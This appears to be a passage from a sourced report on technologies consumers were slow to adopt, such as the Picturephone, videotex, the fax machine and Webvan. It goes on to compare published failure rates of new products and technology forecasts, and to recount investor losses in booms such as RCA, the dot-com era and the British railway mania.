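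Regulation may also have held back videotex in America. Feenberg mentions that antitrust rulings kept telephone and computer companies from combining their technologies, and that a regulator failed to set a standard for terminals. Neither explains why Florida households refused a service that was on sale.

Having to buy a single-purpose machine stopped being an obstacle for those households when they bought personal computers for other reasons. In 1990 only about 3.5% of American homes had both a computer and a modem. America Online (AOL) then signed up millions of people by offering a simple service at a low monthly price and mailing out tens of millions of free diskettes. It sold e-mail and chat, which users of Prestel and Viewtron had also preferred to news. The World Wide Web, free for anyone to use from 1993, took over most of what videotex had offered. Online services reached mass use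 in the late 1990s, about 18 years after Prestel opened.

### The fax machine

Alexander Bain patented a machine for sending images by telegraph in 1843, but the office fax dates from the 1960s. In 1968 Xerox, Magnavox, Litton and others were competing for a market they expected to boom as the copier market had. About 4,000 machines were then handling business correspondence, and one executive predicted that sales would reach 500,000 within a few years.

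Early office fax machines cost $10,000 or more and took six minutes to send a page, according to Time's *Just the Fax, Ma'am*. They worked with few other machines, so companies bought them in matched pairs to connect their own offices, as ETHW's *International Standardization of G3 Facsimile, 1980* explains. The first international standard, in 1968, changed little. A second standard cut the time to three minutes a page in 1976. The third, in 1980, cut it to one minute and let every maker's machines work together, after Japanese delegates offered their patents free of charge.

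The research institute SRI counts 25,000 fax machines in use in the United States in 1970, 250,000 in 1980 and about 5 million around 1990. In 1987, 19 years after the predictions of 1968, American buyers installed about 460,000 machines, up from 190,000 the year before, according to estimates in Tech Monitor. The marketing scholar Steven Schnaars puts the 1987 figure at nearly 300,000.

Buyers had good reasons to wait while fax machines were expensive and few other people owned one. *Critical Mass and Network Evolution in Telecommunications* (Economides and Himmelberg, 1994) includes both reasons in a model of the American market. A fax machine is useless unless other people have one. With 100 machines there are 9,900 possible pairs of sender and receiver, and one more machine adds another 200. In the model, the value of a machine rises with the owner's income and with the number already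 installed. While machines are expensive, no network can form. Below a certain cost, a network can sustain itself if it is large enough, and the smallest size at which it can do so is called the critical mass.

Falling prices are the other reason to wait. Buying now rather than later costs λ = ρp − p′, where p is the price, ρ the interest rate and p′ the yearly change in price, which is negative when prices fall. Economides and Himmelberg assume an interest rate of 20%. At that rate, buying a $2,000 machine a year early costs $900 if its price is falling by $500 a year. Once the price is $500 and falling by $50 a year, buying a year early costs $150.

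Economides and Himmelberg conclude that network growth contributed more than falling prices to the 1987 jump in fax machine sales, because prices had fallen fastest before then. Their price data are doubtful, however. They put the average machine at about $500 in 1985 and $250 in 1987, while a late-1980s article in Time put the typical machine at just under $3,000 and described a new $900 model as a novelty. If Time is closer, prices were still high and falling when sales took off, and their estimate of the network's effect includes some of the effect of falling prices. They also had only 14 or 15 yearly observations and called the size of their estimate "somewhat troubling".

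Differences between countries suggest that the adoption of fax depended partly on rules and local needs. According to *The Emergence of a Mass Market for Fax Machines* (Peterson, 1995), fax was ready for a mass market by 1980. Japan adopted it widely in 1983 because fax scans whole pages and so handles written Japanese far better than telex, which sends individual characters. The United States followed in 1987 and 1988. Tariffs, restrictions on connecting private equipment and expensive long-distance calls delayed widespread adoption in Western Europe until after 1992.

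Sellers caused some of the delay. *Faxed* (2020), Armando Fox's review of Jonathan Coopersmith's history of the machine, blames large companies for protecting older businesses from the 1970s on that fax would have threatened. Of the four cases, the fax is the weakest example of refusal. Before 1980 fax machines were slow, costly and isolated, and offices bought good ones within a few years of their becoming cheap. By then, sending a page by fax cost less than 50 cents, compared with about $12 by overnight courier.

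### Webvan

Webvan began taking grocery orders over the internet and delivering them to customers' homes in the San Francisco area in 1999. It raised between $800 million and $1.2 billion, depending on the account. At the end of its first day of trading, in November 1999, investors valued it at $7.9 billion, compared with $18.3 billion for Kroger, the largest American supermarket company, according to The Seattle Times' *HomeGrocer Webvan a timeline* (2001).

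Webvan's plan depended on automated warehouses that cost $35 million each. The company expected each one to handle 8,000 orders a day, worth $103 on average, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Webvan*. The oldest, in Oakland, was filling 2,160 orders a day in early 2001 and needed about 3,000 to break even, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A typical order was around $70, so Oakland's daily sales were about 18% of the target.

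Half the people who tried the online grocer Webvan never ordered again, and the average customer used it less than twice in three months. Peter Fader, a marketing professor at Wharton, said it solved a "non-problem". Orders did not arrive the same day, and someone had to be home to receive them. Most shoppers forgot items and had to visit the store anyway. If delivery added 10% to the bill, a household spending $5,000 a year on groceries would pay an extra $500 a year to save a modest amount of time.

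Weak demand was only part of Webvan's trouble. One stock analyst, in Supermarket News' *Webvan Vanguard*, had expected a warehouse to reach 3,300 orders a day after six quarters, and the Oakland warehouse reached about two-thirds of that number in roughly that time. A cheaper operation might have survived with demand growing at that rate. Webvan instead planned to enter 26 markets within three years, and it had lost $829.7 million by March 2001, as InternetNews' *Webvan Runs Out Of Gas* reported. It closed that July with 750,000 active customers, according to the Associated Press in *Webvan shuts down, leaving 2,000 out of work* (2001). Its losses through March were about $1,100 per active customer.

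Meanwhile, the British supermarket chain Tesco did well by having staff pick online orders from the shelves of its existing stores. American services such as Instacart later used the same method and added smartphone ordering and same-day delivery. Online orders were still only a few per cent of American grocery spending in 2019, but they rose sharply when the pandemic kept people out of shops in 2020, 21 years after Webvan's first deliveries.

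| Product | Launch | Mass use of what it did | Years | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picturephone | 1970 | About 2010 | 40 | Free calls over the internet; cameras in devices people already owned |
| Videotex | 1979 | Late 1990s | About 18 | Home computers, flat prices, e-mail, the Web |
| Office fax | 1968 | 1987 | 19 | Faster and cheaper machines, a common standard, more users |
| Webvan | 1999 | 2020 | 21 | Picking from existing stores, smartphones, the pandemic |

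### Whether refusal is mostly delay

On one reading of these histories, the technologies consumers refused were usually just too early. In 1989, Schnaars counted the Picturephone, videotex and the computerphone (a desk telephone with a computer inside) as failed forecasts. The functions of all three are now ordinary. The forecasters had a fair idea of what people would eventually want but were wrong about when. The historian Kenneth Lipartito, quoted in *Illusion of Failure* from NYU Poly Archives, makes the related point about the Picturephone that after such a project fails, "others continue along the same road".

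These four cases can't show that refused technologies are usually adopted later, because this section includes only technologies that were eventually adopted. By contrast, Concorde entered service in 1976, and fifty years later no airline sells supersonic tickets. Without a time limit, the claim that supersonic travel is merely delayed can't be proved wrong.

Fax buyers eventually accepted a better version of the machine they had earlier declined. But people still do not pay over $1,000 a month for half an hour of video calls, or buy a $900 terminal for one information service. Instead, they accepted very different offers of these services, which usually added little to the cost of a device they had bought for something else.

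Video calling and online information spread only after several industries had produced cheap computers, cameras and networks, which AT&T could not have brought about by selling harder. Webvan's case looks different because it could have used Tesco's approach in 1999 but chose another. But most American shoppers did not buy groceries online for two decades, including years when better-run services were available.

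### Who collected the gains

The other reading is that demand came eventually, but too late to do the first investors much good. At a return of 10% a year, $100 that arrives in 20 years is worth about $15 today, and $100 that arrives in 40 years is worth about $2. Even an investor who kept all of the eventual gain would usually have done badly, and most of the gain went to other firms.

Webvan fits this reading best. According to Webvan's *Amendment to Form 10-K* (2001), its shares closed their first day at $24.88 and were at $0.47 by the end of 2000. Webvan then went bankrupt. Amazon had helped fund HomeGrocer, a rival that Webvan bought in 2000, so Amazon also lost money on its first attempt. But Amazon had other income, and it started its own grocery service in 2007. In 2012 it also bought Kiva Systems, a warehouse robot maker founded by a former Webvan employee.

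The first companies to invest in video calling and fax lost some money and an opportunity, but they were not ruined. AT&T wrote off the half-billion dollars it had spent on video calling without much harm, because it was a monopoly with steady income from telephone calls. Skype, Apple and Zoom benefited from the technology later. Japanese manufacturers got most of the business when fax machines became popular, but the early machines had been a sideline for Xerox and 3M.

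Videotex offers a clear exception in CompuServe, a company that rented out time on large computers. It opened a consumer service in 1979 to fill machines that stood idle in the evenings. Prices were high and growth was slow, but the service cost little to keep running, and it had nearly 600,000 subscribers by 1990. H&R Block, the tax-preparation firm, bought CompuServe in 1980 and sold it in 1998 in a deal worth about $1.2 billion. Viewtron's owners entered the same market four years after CompuServe and left within three years. How much an early investor lost seems to have depended less on being early than on how much it spent before buyers arrived and whether it had other income.

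### How the end date changes a failure rate

The failure rate for these four cases can be almost anything, depending on the year you count them. In the entries below, a product counts as refused if it had launched but the public had not yet adopted the function it offered.

| Counted at the end of | Launched | Still refused | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 1990 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
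| 2001 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 2015 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 2021 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

Capable observers dismissed video calls too early. Noll saw no sign of wide demand for them in 1992, and a decade later *Invention & Technology* called them a niche product at best. *When Media Are New* still rated their general significance as very low in 2010, the year Skype filed to go public. Noll's critics were more accurate. One reply to him, *Prospects for video telephony*, predicted that households would use video mainly for routine social calls.

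Counting refusals on a fixed calendar date also treats products unequally, because by 2001 the fax had been on the market for 33 years and Webvan for two. It is fairer to compare products at the same age. All four would count as refused five years after launch, but only two would after 20 years. For products that may still be adopted, statisticians use survival analysis, which estimates the chance of adoption at each age and includes a recent product's record only up to its current age.

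A forecast should be judged by the date it names. AT&T's officials made a prediction for 1975 that was too high by a factor of more than 200, and the video calls of 2020 don't make it more accurate. Under the admission rule, the Picturephone therefore remains on the list as a refused product, though video calling as a function is no longer on it.

A study's end date can also be too late, after people have replaced a technology they once adopted. French households began leaving Minitel for the internet in the late 1990s. Offices rushed to buy fax machines in 1987, but the fax was all but obsolete by 2010, according to Thean (2016) in *Reading Room*. A researcher who looked only at what people were using in 2010 would have recorded the fax as a failure.

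## How often new products and technology forecasts have failed

Published failure rates for new products and technology forecasts run from about 20% to 95%. Some of the highest figures have no study behind them. The others differ mainly because people counted different things and used stricter or looser definitions of failure. Some checked forecasts in old magazines, some followed ideas inside companies, and some looked at which groceries were still on sale two years after launch.

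### Forecasts of growth markets

Steven Schnaars and Conrad Berenson made the best-known count of failed forecasts. For a 1986 article in the California Management Review, they compared about twenty years of forecasts of fast market growth with what happened. Schnaars, whose own list of failed forecasts included the Picturephone and videotex, continued the work in his 1989 book *Megamistakes*.

Later writers round the result differently. Influencer Relations' *No Alternative To Megamistakes?* reports that fewer than one in four of the forecasts in the 1986 article had come true. For the book, The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts* puts the share that came true at about 20%, and Management Today's *Back to the future again* (1989) puts it at less than a quarter. None of the three articles states how many forecasts Schnaars and Berenson graded, or how they treated a market that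 grew but not by the forecast date. The failure rate is therefore best treated as roughly 75% to 80%.

Schnaars drew on corporate studies, on Newsweek, Business Week and The Wall Street Journal, and on collections such as *Probe of the Future*, which the engineering company TRW produced in 1966. Many of the forecasts had dates and dollar figures attached. One from 1972 was that Goodyear's moving sidewalks would be a $6 billion business in the 1980s. The lists also included correct forecasts, such as those for video recorders, microwave ovens and express mail, so they can be used to calculate a failure rate.

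The rate covers failures of every kind, though. Human hibernation, which one 1967 forecast expected within decades, failed because nobody could do it. Moving sidewalks worked but cost too much for what they offered. Schnaars thought many forecasts went wrong in this second way, because forecasters fell in love with a technology and never asked whether customers would gain enough to justify the price. None of these counts comes closer to a finding about consumer refusal, but this is his judgment, and he gave no figure for it.

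The business press of the 1960s was also an unusually excitable source of forecasts. Management Today's reviewer called the 1960s the decade when Americans were most willing to predict the future. He complained that Schnaars had dismissed some ideas that looked promising again by 1989, including teleshopping. He was right about teleshopping, since shopping from home over a screen is now ordinary. As with the fax machine, a later count would have reclassified some of the failures as successes.

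Forecasters do much better over short periods. *The Accuracy of Business Week's Industry Outlook Survey* (1988), which Schnaars co-wrote, graded the magazine's yearly predictions for established industries. About 80% of them were right about the general direction of the industry in the coming year. In each of the five industries examined, the specific forecasts also beat a naive method on average. In Schnaars's other study, business writers were wrong about 80% of the time, but they were predicting which new markets would boom within a decade or two, rather than whether an existing industry would do better or worse the next year.

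*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affect its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

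In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. The list is unusually well suited to counting how many forecasts came true, because it has a fixed length and deadline and nobody could edit it afterwards.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts from industry and universities to grade the list independently on a five-point scale. A grade of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, 3 "not yet", 4 "just wrong" and 5 "what were they thinking?" About 45% of the forecasts had an average grade of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and direct satellite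 broadcasts to homes. The worst included human hibernation for short or long periods and the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining.

Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected far more than 45% of their forecasts to come true. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, checked this reading against a second list in the same book, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described those as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds from one to five up to five to one, or probabilities from 17% to 83%. If they thought every item on the main list was more likely than every item on the second, they must have given each main-list item a better than 83% chance.

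Muehlhauser adds three cautions. Kahn and Wiener wrote elsewhere in the book that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Many of the forecasts were vague enough for the judges to disagree about whether they had happened. Since nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same innovations, there is no way to tell whether 45% was good or bad for the time.

Albright's 55% failure rate is well below Schnaars's 75% to 80%, although the two counts overlap because both draw on Kahn and Wiener's book. Two differences probably explain much of the gap. Albright's judges looked back from 2002, so the innovations had about 33 years to arrive, while Schnaars graded Kahn and Wiener's forecasts after barely 20 years. Most of Albright's forecasts also required only some working version of a technology, whereas a forecast of a $6 billion market requires customers as well.

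### Whether nine in ten new products fail

A count of forecasts includes many things that no company ever sold. For products that did reach the market, Castellion and Markham (2013) say in *New Product Failure Rates* that empirical studies since 1977 have put the failure rate at 40% or less. They call the commonly quoted figure of 80% or 90% a myth that has survived through repetition and self-interest.

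*Success and failure rates of new food and non-food products* (Rutkowski, 2022) lists two sets of sources separately. The first set, made up of articles, textbooks, blogs and consultants' websites, gives failure rates of mostly 75% to 95%, with no research that Rutkowski could verify. The second set is surveys and academic studies, and nearly all of their rates fall between 24% and 49%. The marketing scholar Merle Crawford reviewed the literature in 1977 and again in 1987, excluded every report without research behind it, and got about 35% both times. The Product Development and Management Association (PDMA), a professional body, found failure rates of 42% for 1985–89, 40% for 1995 and 46% for 2003–04. Two of those three rates are over 40%, so "around 40%" describes the evidence slightly better than "40% or less".

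These studies usually count a launched product as a failure if it doesn't meet its business unit's goals within a given time. Crawford used a looser test, counting a product as a failure only when managers gave up on it.

The popular failure rates have several origins. In 1961, the Harvard Business Review gave 80% and The Wall Street Journal gave 89%. Later writers could cite those figures, and then cite each other. Writers also often cite the late Harvard professor Clayton Christensen, who studied how new technologies upset established firms, but the figure they attribute to him varies. Rutkowski's list attributes 95% to him, while Oregon State University's *85 Percent of New Food Products Fail* attributes to him a figure of 80% of about 30,000 consumer products launched each year.

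Some writers count abandoned ideas as failed products. An article by Greg Stevens and James Burley (1997), often cited for very high failure rates, estimates that companies need 3,000 raw ideas for one commercial success, but also that half of the products that reach the market succeed. Fortune's *Why most innovations are great big failures* (2014) quotes the consultant Mark Payne's estimate of a failure rate close to 90%, which counts both products that flopped and ideas that never went on sale.

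One study by Robert Cooper, a Canadian researcher on product development, shows how much the failure rate depends on the starting point. *Project NewProd* cites an estimate that of every 58 product ideas, two reach the market and one succeeds, a failure rate of 98% for ideas and 50% for launches. Cooper also reports that of every 100 products developed, companies cancelled 21.9 before launch, while 18.7 failed commercially and 59.4 succeeded. By those figures, 41% of the products developed failed, as did 24% of the 78.1 that went on sale.

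The 85% failure rate that circulates in the food industry is based on a different test, whether a product is still on the shelf. Oregon State University traces it to data from the market research firm Nielsen, reported in 2014, which showed that only about 15% of new packaged goods in the United States were still on sale two years after launch. The figure is an actual measurement, but it measures survival, and a product can disappear without having failed. Rutkowski gives the example of a company that launched a series of products to hinder a competitor and withdrew them once the competitor's product had flopped.

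Even for groceries, estimates of the survival rate depend on which companies' products are counted. The research firm Mintel checked company websites for about 1,500 food products launched between 2010 and 2012 and found that about 66% were still listed at least 18 months after launch. That gives a failure rate of 34%, compared with Nielsen's 85%. The difference in time is too small to explain the gap. Mintel's method probably favoured established brands, which list their products online, while Nielsen's figure included many small producers whose products are often short-lived.

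Inez Blackburn, a marketing researcher, found that products from the 20 biggest food companies failed 24% of the time in American grocery stores, compared with 88% for products from the bottom 20,000 companies. She attributes the difference to research and strategic marketing. But large companies also have brands that shoppers already know and long-standing deals with stores, so the gap doesn't show that spending money on a new product will keep it from failing.

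Many of the people who quote the high figures sell help with new products, and clients who fear failure are more likely to pay for that help. Payne's company advises firms on innovation, and one entry on Rutkowski's list comes from a product-testing business that puts the failure rate at 80% to 95%.

The lower figures are also biased. Rutkowski notes that most of the surveys used unrepresentative samples and relied on one person in each department, who answered after the outcome was known. Managers who judge their own launches by their own targets have reasons to be generous. Surveys of existing firms also miss those that failed so badly that they closed, such as Webvan and Quibi, so they are weakest on start-ups that spent a great deal of money on a single product. Most of the launches they do cover are modest additions to an existing range rather than new kinds of product like the satellite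 phone.

### What Gartner's hype cycle shows

The consultancy Gartner has published a chart called the hype cycle since 1995. It places emerging technologies on a curve of expectations that climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then rises gently to a plateau, where the technologies are in productive use. Investors often take comfort from the chart because it implies that a slump is a normal stage on the way to success.

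The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's hype cycle charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Of the technologies on the first chart, from 1995, object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, had become so common that it no longer drew attention, while "emergent computing" had vanished. Speech recognition, which Gartner thought was nearly mature, took decades longer. The charts covered about 200 technologies, and more than 50 of them appeared in only one year. About a fifth of those that Gartner followed for several years became obsolete before they reached the mainstream.

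In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (August 2024), The Economist estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from innovation through excitement and disappointment to wide use. It also found that six in ten of those that reach the disappointment stage never recover.

The first of these figures does not imply a failure rate of 80%, because many technologies spread without ever going through a slump. If both estimates cover the same set of technologies, and the 20% of all technologies that complete the cycle are the same ones as the 40% of those in the trough that recover, then half of all the technologies fall into the trough and 30% stay there. The other half never slump, and they include both quiet successes and technologies that faded away before anyone got excited about them. The failure rate is thus at least 30%, but the two figures are not enough to determine how much higher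 it is.

Both counts share the weaknesses of the charts. Gartner's analysts place each technology by judgment, not by measuring sales or use. They can also drop an entry because it succeeded, died or was renamed, and a researcher working from the charts has to guess which. Mullany noticed that several important technologies hardly appeared on them. Most importantly, many entries are tools or methods that companies use behind the scenes, such as object-oriented programming, so consumers never had the chance to refuse them.

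The six-in-ten figure also depends on the year of the count. In 2005, speech recognition would have looked permanently stuck in the trough, but almost all phones now have it.

### MIT Technology Review's breakthroughs

MIT Technology Review, a magazine owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has named ten breakthrough technologies a year for 25 years. In January 2026 it published an opinion piece about some of its picks that had failed. According to *Flipping Flops*, from MIT's urban planning department (DUSP), the piece grew out of a course taught by Fábio Duarte and James Scott.

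One of the flops was social TV, from the 2010 list, which was meant to combine social networks with television so that friends in different places could chat while watching the same programme. The excerpt in Genetic Literacy Project's *Breakthrough disruptive technology 'flops'* (2026) describes it as a good idea that relied on the wrong technology. People do chat about programmes while they watch, but on phones and ordinary messaging apps. Another flop was the DNA app store, from the 2016 list, where customers would have their genes read once and then buy services that interpreted the data. Helix, the company behind it, had raised $100 million. It opened the store in 2017 and shifted its attention to hospitals and health systems within about two years.

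The 2015 list included Magic Leap, a start-up whose headset added virtual objects to the wearer's view of a room. It raised more than $2 billion and released its first headset in 2018 at $2,295. The Information reported that the company sold about 6,000 in six months, against a first-year target of 100,000.

Duarte and his students picked technologies because they had flopped, so their piece can't provide a failure rate. Researchers could calculate one from the magazine's lists, which hold roughly 250 dated entries that the editors chose without knowing how they would turn out. A panel like Albright's would have to leave out the many entries in medicine and basic science that consumers never buy, but it could grade the rest.

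### The computing exception

Schnaars found that computers were the only industry in which dazzling predictions had consistently come true. He thought this was because computing costs fell and performance rose year after year, and each improvement opened a larger market, whereas change in other industries was slower and more erratic.

Albright's review supports Schnaars. Judges rated about 80% of the 1967 forecasts about computers and communication as correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright, much like Schnaars, attributes the difference to trends in cost and capability that were already visible in 1967 and continued for decades.

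Some forecasters were too cautious about computers and mobile phones. In 1968 the electronics company RCA forecast at most 220,000 American computers for the year 2000. By 1989 there were already about 45 million, roughly 200 times as many. In the early 1980s, consultants working for AT&T expected about 900,000 American mobile phone subscribers by 2000, but there were more than 100 million. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko accepts that technology forecasts are generally too optimistic, but he notes that the success of computers and wireless telephones surprised even some of their inventors.

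These successful forecasts were mostly about the technology as a whole. "Pervasive business use of computers", one of the four best-rated forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list, does not name a product, a price or a number of buyers. Forecasts for particular products that used computers and telephone lines did much worse. The failed forecasts for the Picturephone, videotex and the computerphone come from the same field and period as the successful ones. In 1984 analysts expected computerphones to become a market of $1 billion a year, but within about a year a computer dealer said that customers saw the computerphone as an expensive PC with a phone they didn't need.

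New products and technology forecasts have continued to fail. Influencer Relations describes how the research firm IDC repeatedly cut its growth forecast over four years for Itanium, a processor for large computers that Intel developed with Hewlett-Packard. Cheaper chips, screens and networks made 3D television, the metaverse, the Magic Leap headset and the Humane pin possible, but buyers still needed a reason to want them.

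Product surveys also show little sign that computing is an exception. Rutkowski reproduces failure rates for nine industries from a 2016 study, ranging from 35% for investment goods to 45% for consumer goods and consumer services. The rate was 39% for software and IT services and 42% for technology products, not far below the 44% for chemicals.

The exception therefore applies to forecasts of what computers will be able to do and how widely people will use them in some form. There is no good evidence that it applies to forecasts about a particular company's product, and AI forecasts include both kinds.

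### The rates compared

| What was counted | Period | What counted as failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth-market forecasts (Schnaars and Berenson) | Mostly 1960s to early 1980s | The predicted market did not appear | About 75–80% |
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | 1967 to 2000 | Judges' average grade was worse than "good prediction that came true" | About 55% |
| The computer and communication forecasts among those 100 | 1967 to 2000 | The same | About 20% |
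| Business Week's one-year industry outlooks | From 1978 | Wrong about the industry's direction | 20% |
| Crawford's reviews of product studies | Studies up to 1977 and 1987 | Missed management's expectations, or abandoned | About 35% |
| PDMA surveys of launched products | 1985 to 2004 | Missed the company's own goals | 40–46% |
| Cooper's launched products | 1970s | Commercial failure | 24% |
| New foods on company websites (Mintel) | Launched 2010–12 | No longer listed after at least 18 months | 34% |
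| New packaged goods in American shops (Nielsen) | Reported in 2014 | No longer sold after two years | About 85% |
| Technologies that fell into Gartner's trough (The Economist) | Charts since 1995 | Had not recovered by 2024 | About 60% |

Novelty explains much of the order of the failure rates. Business Week's writers judged industries that already had customers, and most of the launches in the PDMA surveys went to customers the company already knew. Schnaars's forecasters were guessing about markets that did not exist. The Nielsen figure is the main exception, since a new brand of crisps is hardly novel, but small food producers can launch and drop products cheaply.

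None of these counts is limited to heavily funded technologies that consumers refused. The product surveys don't account for how much a launch cost, and the forecast counts include inventions that nobody ever built. All of them combine refusal with other causes of failure, such as technical faults, regulation and stronger rivals. Most also count shortfalls smaller than three-quarters as failures. A typical PDMA survey counts a product that sold 70% of its target as a failure, but that shortfall is far too small for the list of refused technologies.

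The counts support a range for how often a new consumer technology misses its funders' forecast, which is a broader event than consumers refusing it. The range runs from about 40%, the usual failure rate for launches by established firms, to about 80%, the failure rate among the forecasts of new markets that Schnaars reviewed. Heavily funded technologies could fall anywhere in that range. Their backers can afford research and good engineering, which should help, but they also tend to be selling something unfamiliar and to need a very large market to recover their investment.

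Consumer refusal must be less common than missed forecasts, because it is only one cause of them, and no study has measured its share. If it caused between a quarter and a half of the misses, the refusal rate among heavily funded consumer technologies would be between 10% (a quarter of 40%) and 40% (half of 80%). The quarter and the half are assumptions, so this range is rough and may be wrong at either end. Nothing in the record supports a refusal rate of 80% or 90%. A rate of 1% or 2% is also hard to believe, given how often forecasts of new markets failed and how many of those failures Schnaars attributed to products that weren't worth their price.

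## What happened to investors in earlier technology booms

Investors can lose heavily on a technology that consumers like if they pay too much for their shares, or if so many companies build the same thing that none can charge much for it.

A share in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), the leading American radio company of the 1920s, rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932 (Goldfarb and Kirsch, *Bubbles and Crashes*, 2019). Someone who bought at the peak had lost 97% by then, and even counting dividends, the investment did not regain its 1929 value until the 1960s, when RCA made most of its money from television. Yet the public kept buying radios, and the proportion of American households with one rose from about 40% in 1930 to more than 80% by 1940.

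The dot-com boom of the late 1990s ended in a similar way. In February 2000 investors valued the online toy shop eToys at $7.7 billion, 35% more than the store chain Toys "R" Us. Toys "R" Us took in as much in a single day as eToys had in all of 1999. eToys closed in March 2001, with its shares at nine cents. Its managers were right that people would buy toys online, and Toys "R" Us later went bankrupt too, but eToys shareholders did not benefit. The technology-heavy NASDAQ index fell 77% between March 2000 and September 2002. Adjusted for inflation, it did not recover until January 2018.

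EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) calls it a profitability bust when a boom ends because investors can't turn enough of a technology's real gains into profits to justify what they spent. Widespread consumer refusal would be closer to what it calls dashed expectations, in which a technology does little for productivity or profits for years.

### Bubbles among 58 major innovations

Most studies of bubbles start from famous ones, so they choose cases by outcome, as a list of failed products does. Goldfarb and Kirsch instead started from 58 innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970 and that economists had already identified as important in research on long waves, which are decades-long swings in economic growth. For each one, they read business histories and newspapers of the time and looked for share prices. No index of telephone shares from the 1880s existed, so they built one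 from old Boston newspapers.

Goldfarb and Kirsch call any large rise and fall in prices a boom and bust, but they call it a bubble only if many inexperienced investors came in and a recognisable story about the technology was circulating. By this test, aeroplanes, transistors and broadcast radio had bubbles, while lasers, FM radio and polyester did not. Insulin transformed the treatment of diabetic children, yet there was no speculation in its makers' shares.

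One of four factors that made a bubble more likely was uncertainty about who would profit and how. In the early 1920s department stores broadcast radio programmes to attract shoppers, and RCA broadcast to sell radio sets. Nobody knew whether the money was in programmes, sets or transmitters, so investors could find a reason to buy almost any radio share. Patents could reduce this uncertainty, as they did for the telephone once the US Supreme Court upheld Alexander Graham Bell's claims.

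There also had to be "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depended on that one technology and whose shares the public could buy. A third factor was a story that led many people to expect the same future. After Charles Lindbergh flew the Atlantic in 1927, 127 airline and aircraft companies went public. The last factor was an influx of inexperienced investors. Venture capitalists with less than five years' experience made 10% of venture investments in the early 1990s and 40% in 2000.

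Electric arc lighting shows how the market for shares can affect whether a bubble forms. Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, in 1879, and a few wealthy local businessmen financed his company. Their shares hardly traded, and there was no bubble. In London, where small investors could buy shares and settle two weeks later, a company selling the same system helped set off a bubble in the spring of 1882. British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital in five months, and then share prices collapsed. Goldfarb and Kirsch argue that the crash and the restrictive law that followed left London poorly lit into the 1890s, while Paris and New York had electric light. If they are right, a crash can delay adoption even when nothing is wrong with the product.

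The 58 innovations don't show how often consumers refuse new technologies, because researchers chose them for their importance. A technology like the Picturephone, which few people used, would have had little chance of making the list. The study is better evidence that investors can't predict share prices from public acceptance of a technology.

### Why another study found bubbles in 73% of cases

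*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu et al., 2018) examined the share prices of companies that brought 51 major innovations to market between 1825 and 2000, and found bubbles in 73% of cases. The bubbles were larger when the innovation was more radical, when the public knew more about it, and when it created business for other industries.

This share is not comparable with a count from Goldfarb and Kirsch's list, mainly because Sorescu and colleagues define a bubble as a rapid rise and then a fall in price. They identified bubbles with statistical tests, according to INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), and did not require evidence of novice investors or of a story. Applied to the same list, Goldfarb and Kirsch's definition can only produce the same number of bubbles or fewer. Goldfarb and Kirsch also count a technology as having no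 bubble if its makers had no traded shares, whereas Sorescu and colleagues could only test companies whose share prices they had. Sorescu and colleagues also cover a longer period, which includes the early railways and the internet.

Sorescu and colleagues also found that shareholders who bought at the start of a bubble and held to the end did better than the market. If a share rises from $100 to $300 and then falls to $150, an investor who bought at $100 has made 50%, and one who bought at $300 has lost half. But companies typically issued new shares during the bubble, and issued more when the bubble was larger. Investors therefore put in much of their money at high prices, and as a group they probably earned less than those who bought at the start and held.

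### The British railway mania of the 1840s

Investors in the 1840s had good reasons to like railways. Many who bought into the 1830s boom had done well, and the best lines paid dividends of 10% a year. Promoters of new lines often promised as much. Railway shares roughly doubled in price between the start of 1843 and August 1845. In 1846 Parliament authorised about 9,500 miles of new line, roughly four times the network then open, and construction spending peaked in 1847 at nearly 7% of national income.

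Traffic grew quickly, but the railways needed far more of it. Passenger journeys rose from about 30 million in 1845 to nearly 70 million in 1850. By then investors had put about £240 million into British and Irish railways, which took in about £13 million a year from passengers and freight. Running costs used up around half of that, leaving about £6.5 million, a return of less than 3%. A 10% return would have required about £48 million of receipts, nearly four times the actual figure. The railways did not take in that much until around 1870, when the network was more than twice as long.

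Railway shares had lost about two-thirds of their peak value by 1850, and companies never built around a third of the authorised mileage. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) argues that trustworthy figures available at the time showed there would not be enough demand to produce the profits investors expected. Those who ignored the figures included Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters.

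Competition was also a problem, as early as the railway boom of the 1830s. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, quotes the Edinburgh Review's complaint at the time that "two, three or four rival lines" often started at once between the same places. The rival companies split the passengers, but each had to pay for its own track.

Passengers kept using the railways, and by 1900 they were making more than a billion journeys a year. In 1860 towns were still asking for new lines, although hardly anyone would buy ordinary railway shares after the losses of the 1840s. Another boom followed in the 1860s, which Odlyzko calls a disaster for investors. He says it is debatable whether the gains to society outweighed their losses.

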